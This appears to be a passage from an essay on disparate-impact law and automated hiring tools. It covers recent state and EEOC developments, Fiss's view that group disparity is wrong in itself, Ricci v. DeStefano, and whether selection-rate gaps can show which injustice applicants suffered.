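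State and city laws on automated hiring also still apply. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to pool data from several employers. An audit that followed this example could miss gaps like those in the pymetrics records.

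The EEOC has proposed withdrawing the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the White House was reviewing the proposal. According to ASE's *What's New at the EEOC*, the agency also wants to end the related duty to keep records of how selection procedures affect different groups. Without those records, private plaintiffs would find even the first step of a disparate-impact case harder. Also in October 2026, Law360's *Employment Authority* reported that the Supreme Court would hear a case on disparate-impact liability that could affect employment law.

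### Whether a group disparity is a wrong in itself

Title VII and the EU directives both let an employer keep a practice that produces unequal rates if the practice is justified. Some legal scholars come closer to treating unequal rates as wrong whatever explains them. Owen Fiss argued in 1976 that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection should forbid practices that worsen the position of a group that is already badly off, even if nobody meant them to. On this view, the harm lies in keeping a whole group in a low position, so asking whether each member would have fared better with a different race is the wrong test.

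The health-care algorithm lends this view some support. Nobody needed to intend harm for it to steer help away from Black patients, and relabeling a patient's race would not have changed their score. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) adds a concern about scale. When many large employers rely on the same few vendors, a barrier that one employer might have imposed alone can keep the same people out of many jobs. Another argument for this view is practical, since an auditor can measure group rates without a causal model.

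The main counterargument is that equalizing groups can mean treating individuals unequally. In 2003, the city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than Black and Hispanic ones. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on this case and argues that employers in general face the same pressure, since almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others.

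That pressure exists, but it is greatest when employers expect to be held liable for a gap alone. An employer who can defend a good test has less reason to discard it. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An employer can answer that question without setting a quota, and a test that doesn't measure what the job requires also rejects capable people from the majority.

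Another objection applies only to the view that the gap itself is the wrong. An employer that recommends 60% of one group and 42% of another could close the gap by recommending 42% of each. Some applicants would lose a chance and nobody would gain one, yet on this view nothing wrong would remain. Fiss could reply that the disadvantaged group's relative position would improve, which matters if its members compete with the others for the same jobs. But that argument is about the gap's consequences, which differ from case to case.

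The health-care study is also evidence against using selection rates as the measure of injustice. The program enrolled Black patients at a higher rate than white patients but still gave them too little, given that they were sicker. In the pymetrics data, a gap might reflect a game that has nothing to do with the work, which would give rejected applicants a complaint against the employer. It might instead reflect a real difference in skills that the job requires, in which case they may have a complaint against whoever denied them the chance to learn those skills. A large gap is a good reason to make an employer justify its test, but a regulator cannot tell from the size of the gap which complaint the applicants have.
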